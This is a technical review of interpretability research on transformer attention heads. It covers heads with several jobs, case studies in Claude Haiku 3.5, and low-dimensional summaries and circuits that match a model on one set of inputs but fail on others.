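| "param" | 99.3% | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| New line with three spaces | 0.005% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Anything else | 0.7% | 0.7% | 98.7% |

The head does induction at one token, responds to indentation at another and is otherwise inactive. Neither job disturbs the other, because no token is both "param" and a new line. On prompts without indentation, the second term is invisible. (These percentages ignore all other tokens and the usual scaling of the scores.)

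The jobs are easy to read here only because the example specifies what each direction means. In a real head, the directions have no labels, and earlier heads affect what they carry. For instance, head 1.4 attends more to the argument name from the latest docstring line than to the one from the line before. When the docstring researchers swapped the positional information of those two names, this difference barely changed, but it reversed when they swapped the attention pattern of head 0.4 at the two names. Head 0.4 therefore partly determines where head 1.4 attends.

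Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for separate functions within single heads by splitting each head and neuron layer into its singular directions. They gave every direction a weight between 0 and 1, then trained the weights to keep the model's predictions close to the originals while using as few directions as possible. On indirect object identification and two other standard tasks, a small share of the directions was enough to keep the predictions close. They concluded that heads such as the name movers contain several overlapping subfunctions.

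The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Even a random matrix has singular directions, so finding several in a head doesn't mean that the head has several jobs. Singular directions must also be perpendicular, and the decomposition will mix a head's jobs if the directions they use aren't. Ahmad and colleagues chose the important directions using three narrow tasks, so a direction they could discard might be essential for code or French. The leftover directions would be a sensible place to look for a head's other jobs, but that would require testing the head on other text.

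In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose to stop giving each head a single name. They object that researchers usually pick a task, find the heads that matter for it and name the heads after it, which produces an ever longer catalogue. They would instead label a head's singular directions automatically, as others do with sparse autoencoder features, and describe each head by its position in a continuous space. A head could then have several labels. This avoids choosing one name too early, but someone still has to choose the texts used to label the directions.

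### Mixed attention in a larger model

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* estimated in 2024 that at least 90% of GPT-2 Small's heads have several unrelated roles, which suggests that head 1.4 is not an oddity. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) surveyed all 1,024 heads of the much larger Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. He sorted their attention into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, to an earlier copy of the current token or to a distant content word. He left out about 60% of the total attention, which went to tokens that seem to serve only to absorb unneeded attention, such as the start marker.

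For the median head, the most common operation accounted for 23% of the remaining attention. Oskin classed only one head as nearly pure and 1,005 as diffuse, and concluded that every head runs several operations at once.

The survey is good evidence that clean attention patterns are rare in this model, but it doesn't show that every head has several jobs. Many of the twelve operations are ranges of distance, so a head that always links a verb to its subject would be counted under several of them as the distance between the two words varied. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, the number of nearly pure heads rose from 1 to 191. The survey also measured attention without testing its effect on the output, and it used novels, so it would miss anything a head does only on Python code. Counting jobs would take ablations like those on head 1.4, repeated on many kinds of text.

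The head might also be the wrong unit for such a count. When Bushnaq and colleagues split a model's attention weights into simpler pieces, none of the pieces that form queries and keys was confined to one head, and most had some weight in every head of the layer. They call this only weak evidence that the computations themselves are spread across heads, since a piece can have weight in a head without doing anything important there.

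## Attention heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, on one task and on all data

Oskin surveyed a thousand heads without working out what any one of them was for. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues at Anthropic instead closely examined four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's smaller production models. Their colleagues had already described two of the four, one based on its role in breaking lines of text and the other on its role in answering multiple-choice questions. On a broad dataset, the line-breaking head had several unrelated functions, while the multiple-choice head seems to have a single function much more general than answering multiple-choice questions.

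This is consistent with a caveat in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, the source of the multiple-choice description. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) label heads by the role they play on the prompt under study, and generally don't expect a head to play only that role elsewhere.

### Browsing a head's behaviour

The case studies use HeadVis, an interactive tool that displays a head's attention on passages from a large dataset. The code published by Luger and colleagues sorts passages into ten groups by how strongly the head responds, so researchers can see weak responses as well as the strongest ones. The tool also lists the tokens a head most often attends from and to, and gives each head summary scores. Researchers usually start with a head that has an extreme score.

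One of these is the induction score. In text of the form "A B … A", it measures how much attention goes from the second A to B. Heads in early layers that copy exact repeats score highly. But Luger and colleagues found heads in the middle layers that do a looser kind of induction, which the score doesn't track. One works on rhymes. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" has not appeared before. Other heads match words across languages, or match "aunt" with "uncle".

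Scores from ordinary text can also understate heads that do exact copying, because exact repetition is rare in such text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) scores heads by how far their outputs depart from a prediction based on averages. On natural text, the induction heads scored in the bottom third of the network's heads. On repeated text, four of them had the largest score increases of any heads. A broad dataset includes more of what a head does than a narrow one, but it can be a poor guide to how strongly the head responds to rare inputs.

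### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

An attention pattern shows where a head attends but not why. To explain the "gleam" example, Luger and colleagues used a method from Kamath and colleagues that uses a sparse autoencoder, or a similar dictionary of features, to rewrite each token's vector:

xᵢ = the sum over f of a_f(i) × d_f, plus a remainder

Here a_f(i) is the strength of feature f at token i, and d_f is the feature's direction. Putting this sum into the formula for an attention score gives

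score(i, j) = the sum over f and g of a_f(i) × a_g(j) × V(f, g), plus terms from the remainders

V(f, g) = d_fᵀ W_QK d_g / √d

V(f, g), the virtual weight between the two features, is how much the score rises or falls when f is present at the current token and g at the token it might attend to. Unlike the strengths, which vary with the text, the virtual weight depends only on the head's weights and the dictionary. Researchers can therefore list the pairs of features that contribute most to any score. They can similarly split the head's output into features it reads at the attended token and features it writes.

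For "gleam", the leading pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound. This loose match affected only where the head attended. The output was plain copying, which mapped "this is a line break" to "say a line break".

The method explains each score separately, but the attention a token gets also depends on the other tokens' scores. Kamath and colleagues could compute the pairs for every token, including pairs that lower a score, but they had no automatic way to find which other tokens mattered.

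### The line-breaking study

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. A model receives tokens rather than characters, so to predict where such a line ends, it has to work out how many characters the line has so far, how many it can have, and whether the next word will fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude Haiku 3.5 does this.

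They took varied prose, removed the line breaks and put in new ones so that no line exceeded a set width, which they varied from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model was predicting breaks in the right places with high probability at every width. The researchers traced four main steps:

1. Heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters in the current line. A typical head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. An average token has about four characters, so this gives a rough count, which the head adjusts when the tokens are unusually long or short.
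2. A partly different set of heads counts the characters between one line break and the next, which gives the line width.
3. "Boundary heads" compare the two numbers. Their QK circuits give a line break a high score when the current count is slightly below the width.
4. Later layers compare the number of characters remaining with the length of the likely next word, and predict a line break if the word won't fit.

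Each estimate depends on several heads. One boundary head gives similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17, so the model combines it with others that respond at different distances. Removing the directions that represent the character count had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

That result suggests that the count has a fairly specific use. But the heads that compute it may have other uses, so Gurnee and colleagues looked at what those heads do on a wider range of text. Some that normally attend from one line break to the previous one instead attended to the string "@@". This string appears in git diffs, which record the changes between two versions of a file, and there it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the line break.

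The researchers then inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line length. The heads attended partly to the new string, and the model stopped predicting the line break properly. To test whether any odd insertion would have this effect, they tried 180 two-character strings. With most of them, the line break remained the model's top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or delimiters. Strings that diverted more of the counting heads' attention also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

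The broad data revealed a case where the heads behave differently, which led to a correct prediction of how to make them fail on the original task. A researcher who had looked only at wrapped prose would have had no reason to try "@@".

### A line-width head with three jobs

Luger and colleagues took one of the heads that compute line width and browsed its attention on their broad dataset. They saw three behaviours:

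- **Line breaks.** The head attends from one line break to the previous one, as in the original study.
- **Years.** The model's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head attends from "776" to "1".
- **Split words.** The tokenizer also splits long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head attends from the later piece to the earlier one.

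The head might process these behaviours in the same way, even though they look different to a person. To check, the researchers collected the pairs of tokens for which the head wrote the most and recorded the query, key and output vectors for each pair. They plotted each kind of vector in a few dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers had coloured the points by behaviour using simple rules about the tokens, such as "the earlier token is 1 and the next has three digits", so the plots did not influence how the points were labelled.

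They regard such plots as a source of hypotheses rather than a test. Queries could differ greatly along some direction that has no effect on the attention score, which would produce clusters that don't correspond to differences in the head's behaviour. Behaviours could also differ only along directions that the plot leaves out. The plots include only the pairs with the largest outputs, so they might miss a fourth behaviour with a weak output.

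The virtual weights are evidence against a single rule that would unite the three jobs, such as "look back from the end of a unit to its beginning", where the unit is a line, a year or a word. The researchers looked for the features that the head treats most like a feature for years, and all of them were about years. If the head followed one general rule, features for words or lines should have been among them.

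Luger and colleagues were fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, and saw few examples that fell outside the three behaviours. As a stronger test, they suggest finding weights for three heads that each perform one behaviour and together reproduce the original head. Nobody has done this yet, and it is still unclear whether superposition is involved.

The researchers put every year into the same prompt and found that the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Attention patterns and feature pairs had both suggested that it links "1" to any three-digit ending. The researchers don't explain the cutoff.

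Only 13 of the 1,000 years break the rule, so a random sample of 20 would have a 77% chance of missing every exception. But those 13 are the years 1987 to 1999, which probably account for much more than 1.3% of the mentions of these years in modern text. The researchers had found the right behaviour and features, but their description was wrong about when the behaviour occurs.

### From multiple choice to relevant content

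Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at an answer, at first took attention patterns as given. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, uses multiple-choice questions to explain why this was inadequate. The model answers such a question by choosing which option to attend to, and all of the interesting logic is in how it makes that choice.

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 in which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered "B". A fairly small group of heads carried the information about B to the end of the prompt. Their attention scores depended largely on a "correct answer" feature at the attended token. That feature's effect depended partly on a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question and partly on a constant in the query that is present whatever the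 text.

Suppose "correct answer" has strength 3 at 1945 and 0 at the other two years, and the multiple-choice feature has strength 2 at the end of the prompt. If their virtual weight is 1, the pair adds 6 to the score for 1945. If the constant adds 1.5, then 1945 receives 99.9% of the attention that the three years share. Without the multiple-choice feature, it would still receive 69%. Kamath and colleagues accordingly concluded that these heads tend to attend to correct answers at all times, and do so more strongly when the model has to pick an option. So the narrow study already contained a hint that the heads did more than answer multiple-choice questions.

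To test the mechanism, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature on option B, strengthened it on A or C, and tracked how the model's answer changed. They considered the mechanism confirmed, although they could not fully trace how the model decides that 1945 is correct.

In the Claude Haiku 3.5 example, the question came before the options, and the order may matter. The post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that a model can't mark an option as correct before it has read the question. The post tested three combinations of Llama 3 models and question types, each with at least 90% accuracy in either order. Nearly the same heads contributed most to the right answer in both orders, which suggests that "correct answer" features are not these models' main mechanism. The post acknowledges that the same heads might also use such a feature in one order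 and something else in the other. Nobody has reported this test on Claude, but it would be a simple way to check whether the description holds for multiple choice in general.

When Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads on the broad dataset, none of its top-activating examples was a multiple-choice question. They were not surprised, since such questions are a small part of the data and a model is unlikely to use a whole head for them. They could get only a vague idea of what the head was doing instead from its attention patterns, and the PCA plots showed one continuous cloud with no clusters.

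Splitting the scores into features was more useful. In a text that classifies sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers, the head behaved similarly to how it does in multiple choice. A feature at the current token indicated that the model was about to produce a certain kind of content, and another feature at the attended token marked that content as relevant. The head then copied that content from the attended token. But each text activated entirely different features, so this could be one behaviour or several that look alike.

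The researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up pointing in nearly the same direction. As an invented example, suppose the key weights turn a vector (a, b, c) into (a + b, c).

| Feature | Original direction | Direction after the key weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Sentiment of this review | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |
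| Year | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The features for a correct answer, a review's sentiment, and a year start at right angles to each other. After applying the key weights, the head can't distinguish a correct answer from a review's sentiment, so a query that matches one will also match the other. It can still distinguish both from a year.

In the real head, the features that ended up closest to "correct answer" were other markers of relevant content, and most applied well beyond multiple choice. They had been nearly perpendicular before the key weights brought them together. The same happened on the query side. The researchers' best guess is therefore that the head is monosemantic, and that its general function is to help the model repeat earlier content by finding what the model is about to mention.

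This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the head could merge the two cases without having a general job. The multiple-choice query feature never occurs with the sentiment key feature, and in the toy model of superposition, features that never occurred together also got overlapping directions, since the overlap did no harm. The better evidence is that the merged features share a theme and that the head copies in every case. But "content that the model has marked as relevant" is a loose theme, and a lot of copying could fit it.

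Luger and colleagues are not fully convinced either. They examined only a handful of examples, and their hypothesis isn't precise enough to check. With a clear written description, they or another model could search every example in the dataset for exceptions. The copy suppression account of L10H7 was precise enough for McDougall and colleagues to remove everything but copy suppression from the head and measure the difference, which nobody can yet do for the Haiku head.

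### A clean rule about places

The remaining head had not been described before. Its most common tokens on broad data were names of places, with some names of people and sports teams. Its attention was puzzling because, in a passage about basketball, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets.

The researchers began testing the head on sentences they wrote themselves, and it seemed to attend to whatever did not belong. It attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list.

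The test used 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, though one was not. In 98% of the sentences, attention from the country's name was stronger to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head with no preference would do this about 20% of the time.

The head does this through its weights, which turn a positive similarity between a country and its own cities into a negative one. The researchers computed a query vector for each country and a key vector for each city, then subtracted each set's average from its vectors. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. Before the head applied its weights, a country and its own cities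 had a similarity of +0.17.

The head lowers the scores of the other cities, and the foreign city gets the attention they lose, so the head doesn't need to recognise the foreign city. If four cities score −5 and the foreign one scores 0, the foreign city gets 97% of the attention the five share. Luger and colleagues call this "same-set suppression".

When the researchers returned to the broad dataset, this rule explained only some of what they saw. Some examples had nothing to do with places. In others, the head attended between places in the same region with no odd one out, and in many it was hard to say whether the rule applied. The researchers think they identified part of what the head does with places, but that they can't cleanly separate this part from the rest.

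One example looked like an exception only when judged by its tokens. The head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and the attention score depended most on a pair of features, one for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and one for Zambia at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features at "a".

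The researchers then replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. Both results fit the rule, since the head attended little to "a" when both places were Zambian. With the 51 other African countries, attention was mostly well above Zambia's 0.08, with a median of 0.27.

If a mismatch were all that mattered, another foreign country should have kept attention near 0.87, but the median was 0.27. Same-set suppression may explain the difference between 0.27 and 0.08, but something else about Ivory Coast, or about the word "Ivory", must explain the larger drop from 0.87. The mismatch also differs from the one in the constructed sentences, where a country attended to a city that didn't fit. Here the country doing the attending is what doesn't fit.

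### Telling the outcomes apart

| Head | Description from narrow inputs | Finding on broad data | Most informative observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line width | Measures the length of a line | Also links parts of years and of split words | A years feature groups only with other years features |
| Answer selection | Picks the correct option | Probably finds relevant content in general | "Correct answer" groups with features from many other contexts |
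| Same-set suppression | Attends to the place that doesn't belong | The rule covers part of its behaviour | Many examples don't clearly fit the rule |

The PCA plots supported the case that the line-width head does several jobs, but they were less decisive than the virtual weights. A cloud with no clusters could mean that a head does one job, or that it does several that the plot doesn't separate. The virtual weights showed which features a head treats as equivalent, which bears more directly on whether it does one job.

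The researchers could see the limits of the description of same-set suppression only by applying it to ordinary examples. Once they knew the line-width head's three behaviours, they could recognise them in many examples. They knew the place rule just as precisely, but they couldn't use it to sort the examples.

The researchers needed the narrow experiments as well as the broad data. Nobody saw same-set suppression in the dataset examples before writing sentences to test it, and the 1986 cutoff appeared only when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Reading examples was not enough to tell these features apart, and the differences became clear only when they tested the features on artificially wrapped text.

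We can't infer from these cases how common each outcome is, because the researchers picked the heads by hand and all of them come from one small production model. They chose the line-width head because its behaviours separated so cleanly. The HeadVis evidence mostly concerns where a head attends and what it writes, rather than how the model's predictions change when each behaviour is removed.

The features are another source of uncertainty. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that methods of this kind describe a network with simpler functions than it computes, which makes it hard to predict what the network will do on a different distribution. The year rule is a small example, because the leading pair of features did not show the cutoff.

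Several heads may also perform one function together. Jermyn and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer whose features could each draw on several heads, and compared it with a version that limited each feature to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret. They called this moderate evidence that heads share features.

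Other researchers can now look for more cases. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability research. They generated every page from one dataset, a version of the Pile, which is a large public text collection.

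## Simplified descriptions that fit one set of inputs and fail on another

Attention heads in large models compare query and key vectors that each have dozens or hundreds of entries, too many to inspect directly. Researchers often reduce these vectors to a few dimensions, plot them and describe what they see, as Luger and colleagues did for the line-width head. The reduced version is a numerical description of the head based on a sample of inputs, and it can match the head closely on that sample while leaving out something the head uses on other inputs.

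### How a summary loses directions

To make such a summary, a researcher runs the model on sample inputs and collects the queries q and keys k that the head computes. Singular value decomposition, applied this time to the collected vectors instead of the weights, finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on. It ranks them by how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each. The researcher keeps the first r directions and discards the rest:

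P(q) = the sum over i from 1 to r of (vᵢ · q) vᵢ

and likewise for k. Apart from the usual scaling, the head's attention score then splits into two parts:

q · k = P(q) · P(k) + (q − P(q)) · (k − P(k))

The summary keeps only the top-ranked directions. It first drops any direction that no sampled vector uses, since that direction ranks last. It then drops directions that the sampled vectors use only slightly, whether or not they matter to the model's behavior.

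Suppose the sampled vectors have an average squared length of 9 along one direction, 4 along another and 0.01 along a third. The first two directions account for 99.9% of the total, so dropping the third seems harmless. Now a new input produces the query (1, 0, 3) and two keys, A = (1, 0, 3) and B = (2, 0, 0).

| Version of the head | Score for A | Score for B | Attention to A |
|---|---|---|---|
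| Full | 10 | 2 | 99.97% |
| Two-dimensional summary | 1 | 2 | 27% |

The summary gets the head's preference backwards, and nothing in the original sample would have warned the researcher.

### Brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested simplified descriptions of attention heads in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They replaced a head's queries and keys with simplified versions, left the rest of the model unchanged, and compared the resulting "proxy" with the original model on new inputs.

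Their first models were two-layer transformers trained on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, such as "([]{})". Each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The strings used 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Each layer of the models had one attention head with 32-dimensional queries and keys. The researchers scored the models on closing brackets at least ten positions after the opening brackets they match.

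There were three kinds of test string. Some had a familiar structure, meaning that their pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, but with different types of bracket. Others had a new structure, and the rest had deeper nesting than any training string. The full models were perfect on familiar structures, almost perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

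The head in the second layer finds the matching bracket. Friedman and colleagues collected its queries and keys on 1,000 training strings and built a simplified proxy by keeping only the top singular directions. With four directions, the proxy made the same prediction as the full model nearly 100% of the time on familiar structures. On new structures, its predictions differed considerably from those of the full model, which still handled them. The researchers found the same kind of gap when they sorted the vectors into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of the nearest cluster.

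The proxies kept the distinction between odd and even nesting depths but lost some precision about the depth itself. This distinction is a prominent feature of the queries and keys because there is always an even number of brackets between an opening bracket and its partner. On new structures, the proxies often attended to a bracket an even number of positions away from the correct one.

The proxy failed even on the distribution that had supplied its sample. So many structures are possible that almost any fresh string from the training distribution has a new one. When the researchers tested such strings, the results were nearly identical to those on the longer strings with new structures. The absence of those structures from the sample therefore can't be the main explanation for the failure.

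The familiar test set was misleading because it was easy. Only short structures are likely to recur by chance, so its longest string had 30 tokens. Length wasn't the only difference, since the proxies also did worse on short strings with new structures. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a feature can be essential in hard cases while accounting for little of the variation between vectors. A larger sample from the same source wouldn't fix this, but keeping more directions might.

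Deeper nesting is a better example of missing inputs, since no training string went beyond ten levels. At depths of 11 and 12, a proxy with eight directions failed in some cases that the full model got right. Plots of the vectors suggest that the model uses extra directions at greater depths, and that fitting the proxy to shallow strings discarded them. The researchers offer this only as a possibility, because they hadn't worked out how the first layer computes depth.

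The same proxy reproduced the head's typical mistake at shallower depths of attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low. At greater depths, the proxy's mistakes no longer matched the model's. A researcher could therefore have explained the errors at shallower depths correctly and still predicted the wrong errors on new, deeper strings.

### A proxy that generalised better than the model

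Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that required no sample. They gave all of the second head's attention to the token with the highest score. This "one-hot" version closely matched the model on familiar and new structures, but not on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the model.

The improvement came partly from cases where the model attended most to the right bracket but also attended to others. If a head gives 40% of its attention to the right bracket and spreads the rest over several wrong ones, its output is a mixture that can lead to a wrong prediction. The one-hot version removes the mixture by putting all the attention on the right bracket, so someone who relied on it would have expected the model to handle deep nesting better than it does.

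So a description can depend on narrow inputs even if nobody used any inputs to construct it, because the evidence for the simplification came from strings where it happened to be harmless.

### Code in other languages

The researchers then trained larger models, with four layers of four heads, to predict the next character in Java functions. They reduced one head at a time and counted how often the model's prediction stayed the same among the characters the full model predicted correctly. The reduced heads matched the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The difference was statistically significant at every number of dimensions tested, although the test compared only three trained models.

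How closely a reduced head matched the original also depended on what the model had to predict. Reducing a head made little difference to spaces and Java keywords, which the model can often predict from the text just before them. The gap between languages was larger for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function. When one head, apparently an induction head, was cut from 64 dimensions to 16, predictions of repeated words stayed the same in 75% of cases on Java and in as few as 61% in another language. "It copies repeated words" was still a good description of the head in every language, but the 16 dimensions captured less of how it did so outside Java.

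Some summaries did carry over to new inputs. There was no discernible gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket to close. There was also none in a separate task, where models translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, when the test used "jump" in combinations absent from training. Earlier work found that models that succeed at this represent "jump" much like other verbs, so a summary fitted to the other verbs would already include the directions needed for "jump". Longer commands in the same task produced a small but consistent gap.

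### Answer letters in a 70-billion-parameter model

A year earlier, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) had used the same kind of summary on a far larger model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* studied how Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time on a standard benchmark, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters were close to the 25% expected from guessing.

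The researchers looked for the components that most directly raised the score of the right letter on six topics where Chinchilla did well. They found that 32 heads and 13 neuron layers together accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. Several of the heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it, so the researchers called them "correct letter" heads.

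Each letter came before the text of its option. When the model processes "B", it hasn't yet processed the text of option B, so its activations at that letter can't encode whether the option is correct. Other heads instead bring information about the right option's text to the end of the prompt, and the correct letter heads use it to find the corresponding letter.

To see what these heads match, the researchers collected their queries and keys on 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages and kept three singular directions, which captured roughly 65–80% of the variation. They took the heads' attention from one question and inserted it while the model was answering another. The three-dimensional version steered the answer towards the first question's letter as well as the full version did.

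In a plot of one head's vectors, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each correct letter pointed towards the matching cluster. The choice of prompts partly determined this shape. Four points always fit in three dimensions once their average is subtracted, so prompts with four answer letters tend to yield a three-dimensional summary, whatever else the head can distinguish.

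### Replacing the letters

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three directions represent an item's place in a list. If so, the summary should still work with other labels. They tried several changes to the prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| New separators between options, or no introduction | Little difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P | The summary recovered a third to a half of the lost performance |
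| The numbers 1 to 4 | The model did badly even with its heads intact |

With random letters, the summary worked less well than the full heads. Part of it seemed to represent list position in general, and part seemed specific to the letters A to D. The queries and keys mostly pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but they were shorter, which can greatly reduce attention to the right label. Suppose the right label scores 4 and the other three score 0, so the right label gets 95% of the attention the four share. If both the query and the keys shrink by half, its score falls to 1 and its share to 48%.

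The researchers also summarized the heads' values, which hold the information a head copies, but they couldn't use that summary for this test because it worked poorly with any other labels. The values seem to represent which letter is present, so a summary fitted to four letters probably wouldn't keep the directions for a fifth.

The failure with numbers has a different explanation. The heads paid almost no attention to the number labels and seemed to contribute nothing to the answer. No summary of them could have explained the model's behaviour, because the model wasn't using them. (The researchers also had to change the format of the prompt for numbers, which may have contributed to the poor performance.)

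A researcher can tell the two explanations apart by comparing the summary with the full head on the new inputs. If the full head still does the job and the summary doesn't, the summary has left something out. If the full head has stopped contributing, the model is either failing or relying on other components. Adding dimensions to the summary can fix the first problem, but it can't explain components the researcher never examined.

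Lieberum and colleagues found that the model used largely the same components to answer artificial questions about which option matched a given word, so the account wasn't limited to one benchmark. They offered no evidence about what the heads do in ordinary text. They also wrote the heads' procedure as computer code, but warned that a variable name such as "item numbers" falsely implies that the labels make no difference.

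### A circuit that beat its own model

Researchers also simplify a whole model by keeping only a circuit, meaning the components and connections they think perform a task, and replacing everything else with averages. A connection that the model never uses on the test prompts can disappear in the same way as an unused direction.

Wang and colleagues described a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small that finds the names, rules out any that appear twice and outputs the one left over. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested this procedure on prompts that also repeat the right answer. In the paper's example, Mary and John go to the store, Mary is happy, and John gives a drink to someone, who should be Mary. Both names appear twice, so the procedure rules out both, but GPT-2 Small still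 preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time.

They ran the full model and the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind, and measured how far the right name's logit exceeded the wrong one's:

| Times the right name appears | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with connections restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

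The circuit did better than the full model because the choice of which connections to keep had built in the answer. Only "John" appears twice in the original prompts, so the researchers who found the circuit had kept only the connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition. On the new prompts, the full model detects that "Mary" repeats too, and one later head divides its attention about equally between the two names. In the isolated circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive no information about the second "Mary", so the circuit always suppresses "John", which is always the wrong answer.

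Nainani and colleagues then searched the full model for the components it uses on the new prompts and found the same 26, with no important additions. Restoring 10 connections from the second "Mary" brought the circuit much closer to the model, and restoring a further 10 did the same when "Mary" appeared a third time. The restored circuits still reached only 77–78% of the model's logit difference.

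The description therefore failed because it left out connections that the model has, although all the components it listed were also used on the new inputs. The three-step procedure can't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. The choice seems to depend partly on the order of the names, since the model did better when the right name came first, and one early head attends mainly to whichever name appeared first.

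### When different facts seem to need different heads

Other results suggest that a model changes which parts it uses. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed attention heads one by one until models lost 80% of their accuracy at recalling facts. He compared all the facts each model knew with the easier subset that all three models in its family knew.

| Model | Heads removed: all facts the model knew | Heads removed: shared facts |
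|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, all three sizes | 1 | 1 |

The most important heads also changed between the two sets of facts in the two larger Pythia models, but not in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh attributes the difference to architecture, because groups of heads in Qwen2.5 share keys and values, while each Pythia head has its own. But the two model families also differ in training data and received differently worded questions, so the comparison can't show that architecture is the cause.

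The Pythia result has a more serious problem. Venkatesh reports that removing layer 16 of the largest model destroyed all of its accuracy on the facts it could recall, while removing any one layer reduced accuracy on the shared facts by at most 30%. But the shared facts are a subset of the facts it could recall, so if the model got all of those wrong, it must have got the shared facts wrong too. The two tests may have differed in a way the paper doesn't explain, but as reported, they are poor evidence that the model uses different heads for easy and hard facts.

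The stability of Qwen2.5 is also less informative than it seems. In its two larger versions, the critical head is in the first layer for both fact recall and indirect objects, and damage there could disrupt almost anything the model does. Venkatesh checked that removing random heads from the middle layers did no harm, but a fairer comparison would remove other heads from the first layer. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested another model and found that removing random heads from the same early layers as the suspected ones lowered accuracy by an average of 57.5 percentage points.

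### Different circuits for the same job

Even when researchers find different circuits on two sets of inputs, the model may be doing the same thing on both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Five Pythia models had to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a five-word sequence. The researchers searched for circuits with an automatic method that discards connections that barely affect the output. They used four ranges of word frequency plus a mixture, and ran each search three times with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

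In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits for different frequency ranges shared on average 37% of their combined connections. Two circuits for the same range shared only 38%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search. The low overlap between ranges is therefore little evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

The researchers then tested what the differences did by starting with the connections common to all five conditions and adding those found for only one frequency range. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.76 on that range and by 0.73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other ranges was 81–97% of the gain on the original range. On their own, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model, where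 the estimate was unstable.

The small remaining advantage on the original range was statistically significant with the main ablation method. It disappeared when the researchers set the removed signals to zero, but zeroing also left the larger models barely able to do the task, so the disappearance is weak evidence that the advantage was never real.

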